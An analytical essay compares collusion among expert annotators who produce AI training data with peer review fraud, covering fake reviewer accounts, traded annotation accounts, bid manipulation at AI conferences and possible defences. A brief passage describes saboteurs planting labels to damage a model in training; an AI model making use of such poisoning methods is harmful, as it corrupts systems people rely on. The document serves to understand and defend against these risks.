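# Collusion among expert annotators of AI training data, and what peer review fraud teaches about it

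## How expert annotation and peer review work, and where collusion can enter

Expert annotation is paid work in which specialists write, label, rank or grade the material that developers use to train and test AI models. A chemist may write a problem that current models get wrong, a lawyer may choose the better of two draft contracts, and a physician may list what a sound diagnosis has to contain. The developer often lacks the knowledge to judge the result, so a second specialist checks it. Collusion can enter at this step, because if the two specialists have a private understanding, the check is worthless and the developer cannot easily tell.

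Scientific journals and conferences have had the same weakness for far longer. They too ask specialists to judge other specialists' work, and some authors, reviewers and editors have formed review rings, groups whose members secretly secure favourable reviews for one another. Publishing has a public record of such cases, methods for detecting them, and reforms meant to prevent them. How much of this applies to expert annotation depends on how similarly the two systems work.

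### An expert task from order to use

When a developer finds its model weak in some field, it orders data from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. The order is usually urgent. According to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, clients of the vendor Invisible Technologies may expect it to line up 50 computational biologists overnight and get usable data from them within a week. Developers also order from several vendors and compare the results. This is a useful safeguard, though in a small field the same people may work for more than one vendor.

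The vendor then recruits annotators. At Mercor, one of the largest vendors, candidates take a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent and can retake it up to three times, according to a Contrary Research profile of the company. A pass carries over to later projects. Selected candidates go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, screened candidates more strictly, with an exam in their field and then a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed. Its experts came through direct registration, vendors and peer referrals. Referrals are a sensible way to find people with rare expertise, but they also mean that some annotators know each other before a project begins.

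An annotator may produce a preference label, an ideal answer for a model to imitate or, increasingly, a rubric. A preference label is a judgement that one model response is better than another. Developers train a reward model on these labels, then use its scores to train another model. A rubric is a list of criteria that an automatic grader uses to score responses. For *Xpertbench*, language models drafted the rubrics and experts reworked them, mostly into 15 to 40 checkpoints per task, using professional judgement to give each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10. Shifting weight from one checkpoint to another can change which model comes out ahead, and to an observer the shift would look like a difference of professional opinion.

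A checker, a second specialist, approves or rejects the work. How much this hinders a ring depends on what the checker has to do. In the ByteDance project, at least one other expert from the same field read the finished rubric and asked for changes, and senior experts spot-checked about 30 percent of tasks. A checker who is colluding with the author can approve finished work in seconds. Checking was more demanding in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of laboratory images built with 31 life scientists from the vendor Handshake's network, who both wrote and reviewed tasks within their own specialities. A second expert, and often a third, answered each question without seeing the author's answer. Another expert then reviewed the question and graded the attempts. A task was kept only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus in follow-up reviews.

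Two colluders could beat that procedure too, but they would have to share answers outside the platform for every task, which takes effort and leaves messages behind. The consensus stage is more vulnerable because annotators can be argued into a wrong answer. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a general workflow for expert labels, also puts independent annotation before discussion. The workflow is meant to improve agreement among honest annotators, and any resistance to collusion rings is a by-product.

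A small group often makes the final decision to accept work. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional software tasks, an expert committee is central to recruiting specialists and oversees final acceptance. A dishonest manager or committee member in such a position could pass a friend's work without a checker's help.

Vendors also test annotators with gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in with the real ones. These cost almost nothing to make for pictures of cats and dogs, but for research-level physics, someone from the same pool of qualified and available people has to write the question and settle the answer. Gold questions are therefore scarce in expert work, and annotators who compare notes may work out which ones they are. Many expert tasks also have no single right answer to test against.

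When several people label the same item, the developer combines their labels into one (aggregation), for example by majority vote. With three labels, two people who agree on their answer beforehand outvote the third. But *Thomson* describes experts as "an expensive, low-throughput resource", and an item may have only one label.

Annotators are mostly paid by the hour, and approval of their work decides whether they stay on the project, so every annotator has an interest in who does the checking. The data then goes into training or a benchmark, and the records linking it to a person can become less complete along the way. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, kept expert feedback attached to 394 of its 406 final tasks. Only a model reviewed the other 12, and later changes to tasks and rubrics did not go through a new round of human review. Buyers can't count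 on records even this good. Without them, nobody can carry out a label recall, which means finding and removing every label that a discredited annotator produced and repairing what was built on it.

### Peer review in brief

An author sends a manuscript to a journal. An editor, usually a researcher in the field, either rejects it or sends it to two or three unpaid reviewers, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor then decides. Authors normally do not learn who reviewed their paper, and in some fields reviewers do not learn whose paper they are reading. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers because willing ones are hard to find. For a special issue, the journal gives much of the editor's power to a guest editor, an outside researcher who may invite the papers as well as choose their reviewers.

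Large computer science conferences receive thousands of submissions at once, too many to match to reviewers by hand, so they use bidding. Reviewers look through titles and abstracts and say which submissions they want to review. Software then assigns papers based on the bids, the fit between paper and reviewer, and declared conflicts of interest. Bidding gets papers to reviewers who care about them, but it also lets a reviewer ask for a particular paper.

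| | Expert annotation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the work | Annotator | Author |
| Who judges it | Checker, for pay | Reviewer, usually unpaid |
| Who picks the judge | Vendor's manager or software | Editor, guest editor or conference software |
| What approval brings | Pay and further tasks | Publication, and with it jobs and grants |
| Who can inspect the result | Vendor and developer; outsiders only for public benchmarks | Anyone with access to the paper |

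### What carries over and what does not

Expert annotation and peer review are both short of qualified judges, and those judges tend to know each other. People in a narrow speciality have shared supervisors and laboratories, and have met at conferences. Annotation vendors sometimes recruit from an even smaller pool. "We're now sometimes sourcing named individuals," Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East, explaining that few people in the world qualify for some projects.

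An outsider also cannot easily verify a judgement in either system. A computer can test whether a program runs or check a formal proof, but most expert work cannot be verified this way. Lau and colleagues cite an independent audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert questions from many disciplines. The audit estimated that 29 percent of the benchmark's biology and chemistry tasks have untrustworthy reference answers, which took a further round of scrutiny to discover. Finally, rewards in both systems depend on peers. A reviewer's recommendation can get a paper accepted, and a checker's approval keeps an annotator in work, so peers in both systems have something to trade.

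Annotators have less to lose than scientists if they are caught colluding. A scientific career lasts decades, and a researcher caught in a review ring risks losing their reputation as well as a paper. An annotator may be on a project for a week and lose, at worst, access to one vendor. But short projects also make collusion harder between strangers, who have little time to learn to trust each other, so a ring is more likely to consist of people who already knew each other.

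Confidentiality probably does more harm. Published papers carry their authors' names, and anyone can search the literature for odd patterns years later, whereas training data stays with the vendor and the developer. Annotators sign confidentiality agreements, and Fast Company Middle East notes that they often do not know whose model they are improving. A physicist who notices two colleagues approving all of each other's submissions can tell the vendor and practically nobody else. However, the vendor can hold records that a journal lacks, such as working times, rejected drafts and every decision by every account, so the evidence may well be richer in annotation, even though far fewer people can examine it.

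Blinding also guards against collusion. A checker often does not know whose work they are checking, so they cannot deliberately favour a friend. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers have the same protection in principle. In both cases it fails once the two parties communicate, since a phrase agreed in advance or a message with the task's title is enough to identify the work.

### What counts as collusion

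People collude when they secretly coordinate judgements that others believe are independent. A ring is a group that colludes to benefit its members or to push a result.

Collusion requires an understanding between people, but annotators' labels can look the same without one. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers is cheating alone, yet if the checker uses the same chatbot, the two will agree suspiciously often without ever having communicated. Two spectroscopists from one laboratory may make the same wrong call in good faith because the same person taught them both. Experts may also coordinate openly, settling a disagreement in a follow-up review that the developer arranged. The best evidence of collusion (messages, shared payments, a pattern in who got whose work) lies mostly outside the labels. Agreement alone should not be treated as proof of collusion, and a wrong answer that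 passed its check is even weaker evidence.

A harder case is a pair of annotators who recognise each other's style and start approving each other's work without discussing it. It seems right to call this collusion if each approves because the other does. The developer loses the independent check it paid for, just as it would if the two had planned this.

Collusion rings can have quite different motives, but the most common is probably easier pay. Members approve each other's careless work, share answers to qualification tests, or copy to save time. They hardly care which labels they submit, so they leave poor data scattered across the dataset.

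A ring that seeks an advantage for an employer or a cause cares about the content of the labels, but only on a few items. Physicians with ties to a drug maker might rank answers that recommend its product slightly higher. Annotators with a stake in one developer might write benchmark tasks that suit its model. They have a strong reason to be accurate on other items, because a good record makes their biased work less likely to be questioned.

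The remaining aim is to damage a model deliberately. A saboteur wants certain labels to survive into training and may not care about the money, so it can be reasonable for them to do months of excellent work to achieve this. Peer review fraud is a poor guide to this aim, because members of a review ring want papers accepted and believed, and gain nothing from making the literature worse, even if they do. A ring can also serve more than one aim. If it formed to save its members effort, someone who wants a particular result could pay the ring to produce it.

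### Pay, numbers and the size of a pool

Spending on expert annotation has grown quickly. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million in new funding for Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, and said the company's network had more than five million experts. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, who relayed The Information's account of a financial document. About 91 percent of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds, or roughly $400 million, went to Mercor's expert contractors.

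*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Averages are much lower. Contrary Research put Mercor's at $85 an hour in October 2025. Rates also vary widely between vendors. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners on 4 December 2026. An annotator who loses one of the best-paid positions may find nothing comparable elsewhere, which is a reason to want friendly checkers.

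The figure of five million counts everyone in a network, across every profession. In October 2025, Contrary Research put Mercor's active contractors at just over 30,000. The pool for one task in one speciality is much smaller still. The 71 experts behind *OfficeTown* covered eight professional domains, an average of about nine people per domain.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used smaller pools than that in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, which examined whether models that answer hard science questions correctly had derived the answer or reached it by a shortcut. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. A model found the right answer without the number theory, by estimating the size of the primes and testing odd numbers near that estimate until a product matched. Some mathematicians would consider that a good method. The written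 guidelines accept search where it is a legitimate way to solve the problem, so the label depends on an expert's judgement of what the problem was meant to test.

The team had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions (101 in mathematics, 100 in physics and 99 in chemistry) as shortcuts or clean derivations. The specialists were eight mathematicians, seven physicists and six chemists. Each solution had one expert, who labelled it and later rechecked the label for mistakes, but no second expert checked it.

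The team used 180 of those labels to tune an automatic judge, a panel of three AI models, and 120 to test it. The panel then assessed 3,528 solutions from eleven models. If the chemists split their share evenly, each supplied about 16 labels, and any two of them together supplied a third of all the chemistry labels. Nothing in the paper gives reason to suspect anyone, but the design could not have exposed a pair who had agreed on their answers. The panel matched the experts on 75.4 percent of solutions overall and on 64.9 percent in chemistry. Without a second expert label for each solution, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement in chemistry comes from the panel's errors and how much from the chemists', so a few dishonest labels would go unnoticed. Stronger models have come out since and may match experts more closely, but a judge tuned on expert labels picks up any errors in them.

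Adding a checker would help, though less than one might hope with so few people. Suppose a ring has *k* members in a pool of *n*, and the vendor picks each checker at random from the *n* − 1 people who did not do the work. The chance that a member's task goes to a fellow member is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For two friends among six chemists, that is one in five. If one of them does 16 tasks, about three can be expected to go to the other, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 percent. In a pool of a thousand, that chance is under 2 percent. Two colluding chemists among six could therefore expect to check some of each other's work without manipulating the assignments, but about four-fifths of their work would still go to someone outside the ring. To check more of each other's work, they would have to influence who checks what.

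## Getting in: false identities, borrowed credentials and traded accounts

The example of the six chemists assumed that every account belongs to a different person. Suppose one of them opens two more accounts under other names. They then hold three of eight accounts, and if the vendor picks checkers at random, the chance that a piece of their work comes back to them for checking is 2/7, or about 29 percent. For two friends with one account each, it was 20 percent. The lone cheat also doesn't need to persuade an accomplice who might later confess. The developer loses its independent check just as it would with a ring, although one person with several names is not strictly a ring. A real ring can multiply its accounts the same way.

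### How authors reviewed their own papers

Some journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, and an author can exploit this with little more than a free email account. When submitting a paper, the author names a suitable scientist as a reviewer and gives an email address that looks like the scientist's but that the author controls. The editor accepts the suggestion, and the journal's software sends an invitation with login details to that address. According to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, ScholarOne, which several large publishers used, let whoever received the invitation sign in under the name the author had typed, without checking their identity further. The author then writes a favourable review and submits it under the scientist's name.

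Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher of medicinal plants, posed as reviewers of his own papers at several journals published by Informa Healthcare. An Informa manager explained his method in *Korean plant compound researcher faked email addresses* (2012), an article on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. Moon invented some of the reviewers, but others were real scientists whom an editor could look up. The reviews were nearly always favourable but also suggested improvements, as a real reviewer would. Claudiu Supuran, who edited one of the journals, noticed that almost all the reviews came back within 24 hours, when editors normally have to chase busy reviewers. In 2012 he confronted Moon, who admitted to posing as some of the reviewers and asking colleagues to provide other reviews. Informa's journals retracted 28 papers. Moon complained, self-servingly but correctly,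 that editors are supposed to check the reviewers authors suggest.

The scheme at SAGE's *Journal of Vibration and Control* was larger. In May 2013 an author told the journal's editor, Ali Nayfeh, that two people claiming to be his reviewers had emailed him. Reviewers do not normally contact authors, and both had used Gmail accounts. SAGE wrote to the supposed senders at their institutional addresses, and one scientist replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field. About 20 people investigated for 14 months. They compared the wording of reviews, the reference lists and the time each review had taken, which was sometimes a few minutes, and found 130 suspicious accounts. In 2014 SAGE retracted 60 papers, nearly all co-authored by the engineer Peter Chen. Scientific American reports that for most of the 60, the journal had used only reviewers nominated by the authors.

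Vence's *Peer Review Manipulation?* reports that staff at the publisher BioMed Central found misspelled reviewer names and mismatched email addresses during final checks on manuscripts. The company then searched all its journals and retracted 43 papers in 2015. BioMed Central's *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015) says that authors had given the publisher the names of agencies that guarantee a favourable review for a fee. The publisher could not tell whether researchers whose papers were affected knew that an agency had invented their reviewers.

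Later in 2015 Springer retracted 64 papers from ten journals, after an investigation that began with an editor's hunch about some suggested reviewers, according to Vence, in *Another Mass Retraction*. One of the journals was *Tumor Biology*, from which Springer retracted another 25 papers in 2016, for compromised review and other problems, and 107 more in 2017. The reviews of those 107 carried the names of real researchers with false email addresses. Springer had looked for fraud at the journal in 2015 but missed much of it, and later acknowledged that the extent had not been obvious then. It found the 107 papers through a deeper manual search and extra screening of new papers. By 2017 publishers had retracted around 450 papers for fake reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017).

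In all these cases the first clue came from the circumstances of a review (a fast reply, a stray email, a misspelled name) and had little to do with its scientific content. This is discouraging for expert annotation, where a checker's approval may be a single click with no text to examine. Such clues also become less useful once cheats learn about them. In Quartz's *It's surprisingly easy to game scientific publishing's most important method*, an interviewee from Retraction Watch doubted that cheats were still returning reviews so quickly, now that everyone knew how Moon's editor had noticed him.

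Sensible rules could also fail when editors did not follow them. Retraction Watch's *Editors say they missed fairly obvious clues of third party tampering* (2016) describes a journal whose policy was to use no more than one suggested reviewer per paper. Its executive editor accepted two for a manuscript submitted in August 2015. Both agreed within a day to review it, and a few days later the journal had glowing, ungrammatical reports in the names of prominent researchers at Ivy League universities.

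A cheat can also get in by taking over somebody else's account. In 2012 the Elsevier journal *Optics & Laser Technology* retracted 11 papers after an unknown person broke into an editor's account and assigned papers to fake reviewers. Elsevier did not implicate the authors and invited them to resubmit.

### Why a university address proved weak evidence

Most of these schemes depended on free email accounts, so the obvious remedy was to require an address from a university or other known institution. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), by STM, an international association of academic publishers, leaned toward this remedy. STM had asked 12 publishers which kinds of identity fraud they encountered most often. Fake non-institutional addresses ranked first of ten, and fake accounts created through a compromised or corrupt administrator at an institution ranked last. But the publishers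 were giving educated guesses about frauds they had already discovered, and an impostor with a convincing university address is less likely to be discovered.

OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that runs peer review for most of the leading AI conferences. Its staff investigated several conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025, and identified 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Shah, Bok and colleagues published the results in August 2025 in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*. The holders of all 94 profiles had confirmed their email addresses by clicking a link that OpenReview sent them. Reputable universities hosted 92 of the addresses, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions.

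Many of the impostors had used email aliases, which are extra addresses that lead to the same inbox. Universities often let members and visitors create them. A dishonest researcher, or an accomplice at another university, would create an alias resembling the name of someone else at the university that issued it, sign up as that person, and claim that person's publications. The conference's organisers then saw a well-qualified reviewer with a working university address. The researcher could bid to review their own paper, and would then recommend accepting it. Some created several profiles to improve their chances of getting their paper. Others teamed up with a second dishonest researcher and favoured each other's papers. Many conferences import reviewers from the year before, so organisers may keep inviting an undetected impostor.

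Shah and colleagues do not say how many profiles the staff examined, so we cannot turn the 94 into a rate. But the 94 do show that a confirmed address proves little about who is using it. The confirmation link shows that somebody controls the inbox, and the domain shows that a university gave somebody access to it, but the person reading the mail may not be the one named in the address. A university address is still useful because, as STM also points out, the university usually has a record of who used the inbox. That makes it much easier for an investigator to trace a cheat afterwards than with a throwaway Gmail account.

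### The trade in annotation accounts

Vendors already ask for much more than an email address. Scale AI's platform Outlier, for example, collects an annotator's name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that people still buy, sell and rent accounts there. Outlier pays each country's customary rates, so an account in Europe or North America earns far more than one in Kenya or India for similar work.

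In one experiment the reporters posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He began the application through a residential proxy, which made him appear to be connecting from a home in Spain. The confirmation code arrived on Bartolome's phone, and Outlier asked for his photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they did not find out whether Outlier would have approved the account. But someone in Bartolome's position could have uploaded his own genuine ID and handed over the account without forging anything.

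The reporters then advertised under the name "Tudor" for someone to work on an existing account for 40 percent of the pay. "Victor", from Kenya, offered to do mathematics, chemistry and biology work, and said the owner of a Canadian account was giving him half the pay. "Mugo" offered a team for mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts. He also complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out why.

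Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell. One seller took $100 from the reporters for an account and never delivered it, so some of the accounts on offer may not exist. But two of the workers showed images of accounts they said they had used. The market also extends beyond one chat group. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups trading real and fake accounts, about 40 of which have been removed. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it watches for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts. It did not directly say whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the work.

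The account trade is mostly about wages, and buying an account is not in itself collusion. Some of the hidden workers may be very good. Victor said that accounts get suspended for poor work, which gives him a reason to be careful. The risk of collusion arises because someone like Mugo may control dozens of accounts that the vendor takes for independent experts. If some of those accounts write tasks and others check them on the same project, he can have his team approve its own work. A vendor that believes it has 40 separate people would have little reason to look for this. AlgorithmWatch does not report that anyone did it.

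### What vendors check at entry

Mercor puts candidates through an AI interview and identity and background checks, and it can add monitoring. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows "Katya", a former journalist and marketing writer, whose job offer also required her to install monitoring software on her computer.

These checks would stop an applicant posing as a chemist who does not exist. An identity document ties the account to a real person, a background check examines that person's history, and an interview gives some indication of whether they understand the subject. But a real chemist can pass all three and then let somebody else do the work. Since a pass in a Mercor interview carries over to later projects, the task may come long after the interview. Requiring a second login code does not solve this, because an owner who has agreed to share an account will pass the code on. STM concedes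 that there is no straightforward defence against a user who does so deliberately.

Monitoring software comes closer, since it can record the computer used for the work. It would have more difficulty catching an account owner who types in someone else's answers. The answers may also come from AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their positions for entering such answers.

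Publishers distinguish between knowing who a user is and having evidence that the user is a genuine researcher. If a publisher can have only one, STM considers the first more valuable because it gives the publisher someone to hold responsible. Vendors are ahead of publishers in establishing who a user is. *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (Lloyd, 2026) found that most editorial platforms still accept a personal email address as proof of identity and carry out few other checks. But a vendor also has to know that the verified expert is the one producing the labels, and publishers' experience is less useful for that.

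### Which defences a vendor could copy

Publishers' most direct response to fake reviewers was to stop relying on authors' suggestions. BioMed Central switched off the form in which authors entered reviewers' names, on the grounds that it had made the fraud too easy. Authors could still suggest reviewers in a cover letter, as Retraction Watch's *BioMed Central retracting 43 papers for fake peer review* explains. Informa told editors to get at least one review from someone the author had not suggested. Robert Lindsay, one of the editors of *Osteoporosis International*, often used the suggestions as a list of people to avoid. Authors had suggested relatives, colleagues from their own department and students they supervised, and one woman had suggested herself under her maiden name.

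Annotators do not normally nominate their checkers, but they do refer colleagues to vendors, and Lindsay's approach would work well for referrals. A vendor can record who referred whom and never let either check the other's work. This requires no new personal data and excludes no honest applicant, but it reduces the number of available checkers. If one of six chemists referred two of the others, only three people remain who can check that chemist's work. I expect most vendors could manage with fewer checkers, except in the smallest pools, where they could bring in a checker from outside. The rule would not stop a ring whose members apply separately.

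Linking a reviewer to past papers is a stronger test of identity. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same email address or account as the new profile. The platform can also make the reviewer log in through ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identifier, and match that identifier to the papers. A vendor could ask a physicist to do the same, and an impostor who had only copied the physicist's publication list would fail. The ORCID account must be linked to established papers because ORCID itself neither verifies identities nor prevents duplicates. The method reveals little private information, since the papers are public, but it is useless for the many lawyers, physicians and engineers who have never published. A professional register is a poor substitute because it can confirm that a certain lawyer exists, but not that the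 applicant is that lawyer.

For people without a record, Shah and colleagues suggest vouching. The preprint server arXiv already requires newcomers from unverified institutions to find an established author who will vouch for them. The proposal adds consequences that spread through the vouching network, so that a person who vouches for a cheat is also penalized. STM raises the same idea but leaves open what the consequences should be.

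If vouching for a cheat carries no penalty, ring members will vouch for one another freely. A severe penalty, though, will lead honest experts to vouch only for close friends, which fills the pool with people who already know each other and shuts out newcomers without connections. It would also give a voucher who discovers the fraud a good reason to keep quiet. A moderate approach seems best, in which the vendor reviews the work of everyone the cheat vouched for and of whoever vouched for the cheat, but spares a voucher who reports the problem. Vouching should also count as a connection when the vendor assigns checkers.

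Vendors have their clearest advantage over journals in removing duplicate accounts. Elsevier tried consolidating accounts across 100 of its journals in the hope that fakes would stand out, but journals do not pay their reviewers and know little about them. A vendor can compare identity documents, tax numbers, payment accounts and devices. This should catch one chemist with three accounts in the same name or paid into the same bank account. It will often miss rented accounts, whose owners have their own documents, receive their own pay and pass on a share later. Shared devices or connections may expose rented accounts, but vendors should ask about a match before banning anyone, because two honest annotators in one household will also share them.

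A vendor also cannot see whether its annotators have accounts at another vendor, so a developer that compares two vendors' labels may be comparing one person's work with itself. Vendors could find the overlap by exchanging identity data, but that would spread sensitive records more widely, so it would be safer to exchange it only for projects where independence matters most.

The framework in STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends matching the strength of the check to the risk, and offering other routes to people who cannot pass the usual one. It remains voluntary, and Lloyd reported in April 2026 that relatively little had changed. He argues that small obstacles are useful because most fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that need cheap identities in bulk, and a little extra cost can make them unprofitable. This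 argument applies well to an account dealer like Felix, who said he got ten accounts a day, but poorly to a few well-paid specialists, who can easily put up with an hour's inconvenience.

Vendors could apply the principle by verifying people with more power more strictly. A checker or project manager, who can approve many annotators' work, could face stricter checks than someone writing a first task. A vendor could also call annotators at irregular intervals and ask them to explain a recent submission. Someone who had rented out their account would struggle to do this unless the real worker had briefed them. A ten-minute call is far less intrusive than constant recording, but judging the answers well takes a specialist's time.

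The intrusive alternatives have already caused disputes. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under EU data protection law, in four European countries, over Outlier's tracking and identity checks. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company passes annotators' data to third parties without their consent. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found wrongdoing, but whatever they decide, a vendor that collects images of faces and passports risks leaking them.

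Stricter checks can also lock out good annotators. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes how online videos taught Nigerians to evade Outlier's location rules, and how the company responded to the rush with strict identity checks that froze thousands of accounts. Some of the annotators locked out had worked there for months. They had also broken the location rules, but a false location isn't evidence of bad labels, let alone collusion.

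Losing honest people from a small pool directly helps a ring. If an intrusive check persuades one honest chemist in a pool of six to leave, the chance that work by one of two colluding friends goes to the other for checking rises from 20 to 25 percent. The friends may have nothing to fear from the intrusive check. They are real chemists with genuine doctorates who use their own names and do their own typing, so no identity test will reveal their agreement.

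## Getting assigned to one another's work

Two colluding experts have to influence the assignment if they want to check more of each other's work than chance would give them. The best evidence on how people do this comes from computer science conferences, where the software that matches papers to reviewers relies heavily on what the reviewers themselves report.

### How conferences match papers to reviewers

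A conference starts by scoring how well each reviewer fits each paper, based on the reviewer's bid and the text similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own publications. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) explain in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* how they combined the two for AAAI 2021, an AI conference with over 9,000 submissions. They computed an expertise score between 0 and 1 from text similarity and subject keywords, then raised it to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for an eager bid, 1 for no bid and 20 for a refusal. A refusal lowers a score of 0.5 almost to zero, while an eager bid raises it to 0.84, above the score of a better-qualified reviewer who has 0.8 and did not bid.

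Software then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Every paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, often three. No reviewer may exceed a maximum load or review a paper with a known conflict of interest with its authors. The usual method uses no randomness, so a reviewer who raises their score for a paper far enough is certain to get it.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, using data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, another AI conference. One dishonest reviewer bid for a target paper and against all the others, while everyone else bid normally. A reviewer whose publications were the eighth-best match for the paper was never assigned it without bidding, but always got it when bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match got it more than a quarter of the time.

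Some real overlap in expertise still helps. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, treats this overlap as a practical condition for plausible collusion, because reviewers from outside a paper's area are rarely serious candidates to review it. Members of a ring will therefore usually share a speciality. Even at a conference with 10,000 reviewers, they compete for one another's papers mainly with people who work on the same topic.

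Colluders could still manipulate the match if bids were abolished. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, used NeurIPS 2023 data to test whether an author and a reviewer could raise the text similarity between their papers. Of the reviewers who had ranked 1,001st for a paper, 67 percent reached the top five, although they did not work on similar topics. When every reviewer's profile had to contain ten past papers, only 19 percent of attempts reached the top five.

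### What Littman described and what investigators confirmed

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, brought collusion rings to wide attention with a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. He described a ring at an AI conference he did not name. Reviewers saw papers without the authors' names, so the members told each other the titles of their submissions. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid for one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned one wrote a very positive review. Members occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

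Littman relied on the conference's programme chairs, who had found and documented the ring. Since neither he nor they published the details, outsiders cannot tell how many people took part or which papers got in. He told Times Higher Education, in *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), that many scholars had since contacted him about similar behaviour in other parts of computer science and in the review of grant applications. An investigator could follow up these reports, but they prove little by themselves.

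A death in computer architecture, the field of computer hardware design, prompted Littman to write. Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide in June 2019, the local broadcaster WUFT (2021) reported. In notes to friends, he had complained of pressure from his supervisor over a conference paper. WUFT later reported that one university inquiry had found insufficient evidence to confirm that the supervisor had mistreated him. Littman wrote only that a junior researcher "may have" taken his life rather than continue in a "possible" collusion ring.

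Rumours about reviewing at the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) led to two early inquiries, and neither found wrongdoing. In *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, Falsafi and Torrellas, the chairs of the two sponsoring groups, announced that their committee had found "no evidence of misconduct" in the review of the paper it investigated. SIGARCH's *Information about the ISCA19 investigation* explains that two of the investigating committee's four members were leading members of the conference's own programme committee, and the other two were senior people in the same field.

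In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential details of submissions and reviews. ACM, the main professional society for computing, then hired outside lawyers and forensic investigators. They spent over 800 hours contacting about 75 members of the programme committee, interviewing roughly 20 people and examining several devices.

ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. The same people had colluded to support one submission by asking others to draft messages for the conference's review system. An ISCA author had coerced a co-author into going ahead with a submission despite the co-author's repeated doubts about its results. The investigators also found breaches of reviewer confidentiality at two other conferences.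 They suspected further wrongdoing but could not tie it to particular people. Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

ACM named nobody, and its announcement does not mention manipulated bids or the cause of Chen's death. The affair therefore confirms that insiders broke confidentiality and coordinated over a paper, but not how any of them got into a position to help. Littman's account describes that step, but the public evidence for it is weaker. The affair is more useful as a warning about investigations, because colleagues who interviewed colleagues found nothing, and the proof came from a leak and from people's devices. A vendor can read messages on its own platform but not those on its annotators' phones.

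### Partners who have never met

Reviewers can collude with strangers. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) found reviewers advertising for partners in public chat groups and on social media. Each partner would bid on the other's paper and give it a high score if assigned to it. Xing and Brian reproduce three such threads and say that new ones appear every submission season, but nobody knows how many of these deals go through.

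It is surprising that any do. Once a reviewer has a partner's paper, an inflated review costs effort and risks punishment, while the reward depends on what the partner does with a different paper. A selfish reviewer would take the favour and return an honest score. Since both can foresee this, a one-off deal between strangers should collapse, however valuable a publication is. Xing and Brian argue that repetition rescues it. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, conference deadlines come round every few months, and members of the chat group can expose a partner who cheats. In their model the deal holds if

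δ ≥ (*dπ* + *e*)/*b* + *c*/(*ρb*)

Here *δ* is the weight a colluder puts on the next round, including the chance that the partnership lasts that long, and *b* is the value of one inflated review. The chance that an inflated review leads to detection is *d*, and the penalty is *π*. Writing a convincing review takes effort *e*, and *c* is what the colluder gives up by using a bid. The chance that a bid secures the paper is *ρ*. If *ρ* falls, the right-hand side rises and fewer partnerships survive.

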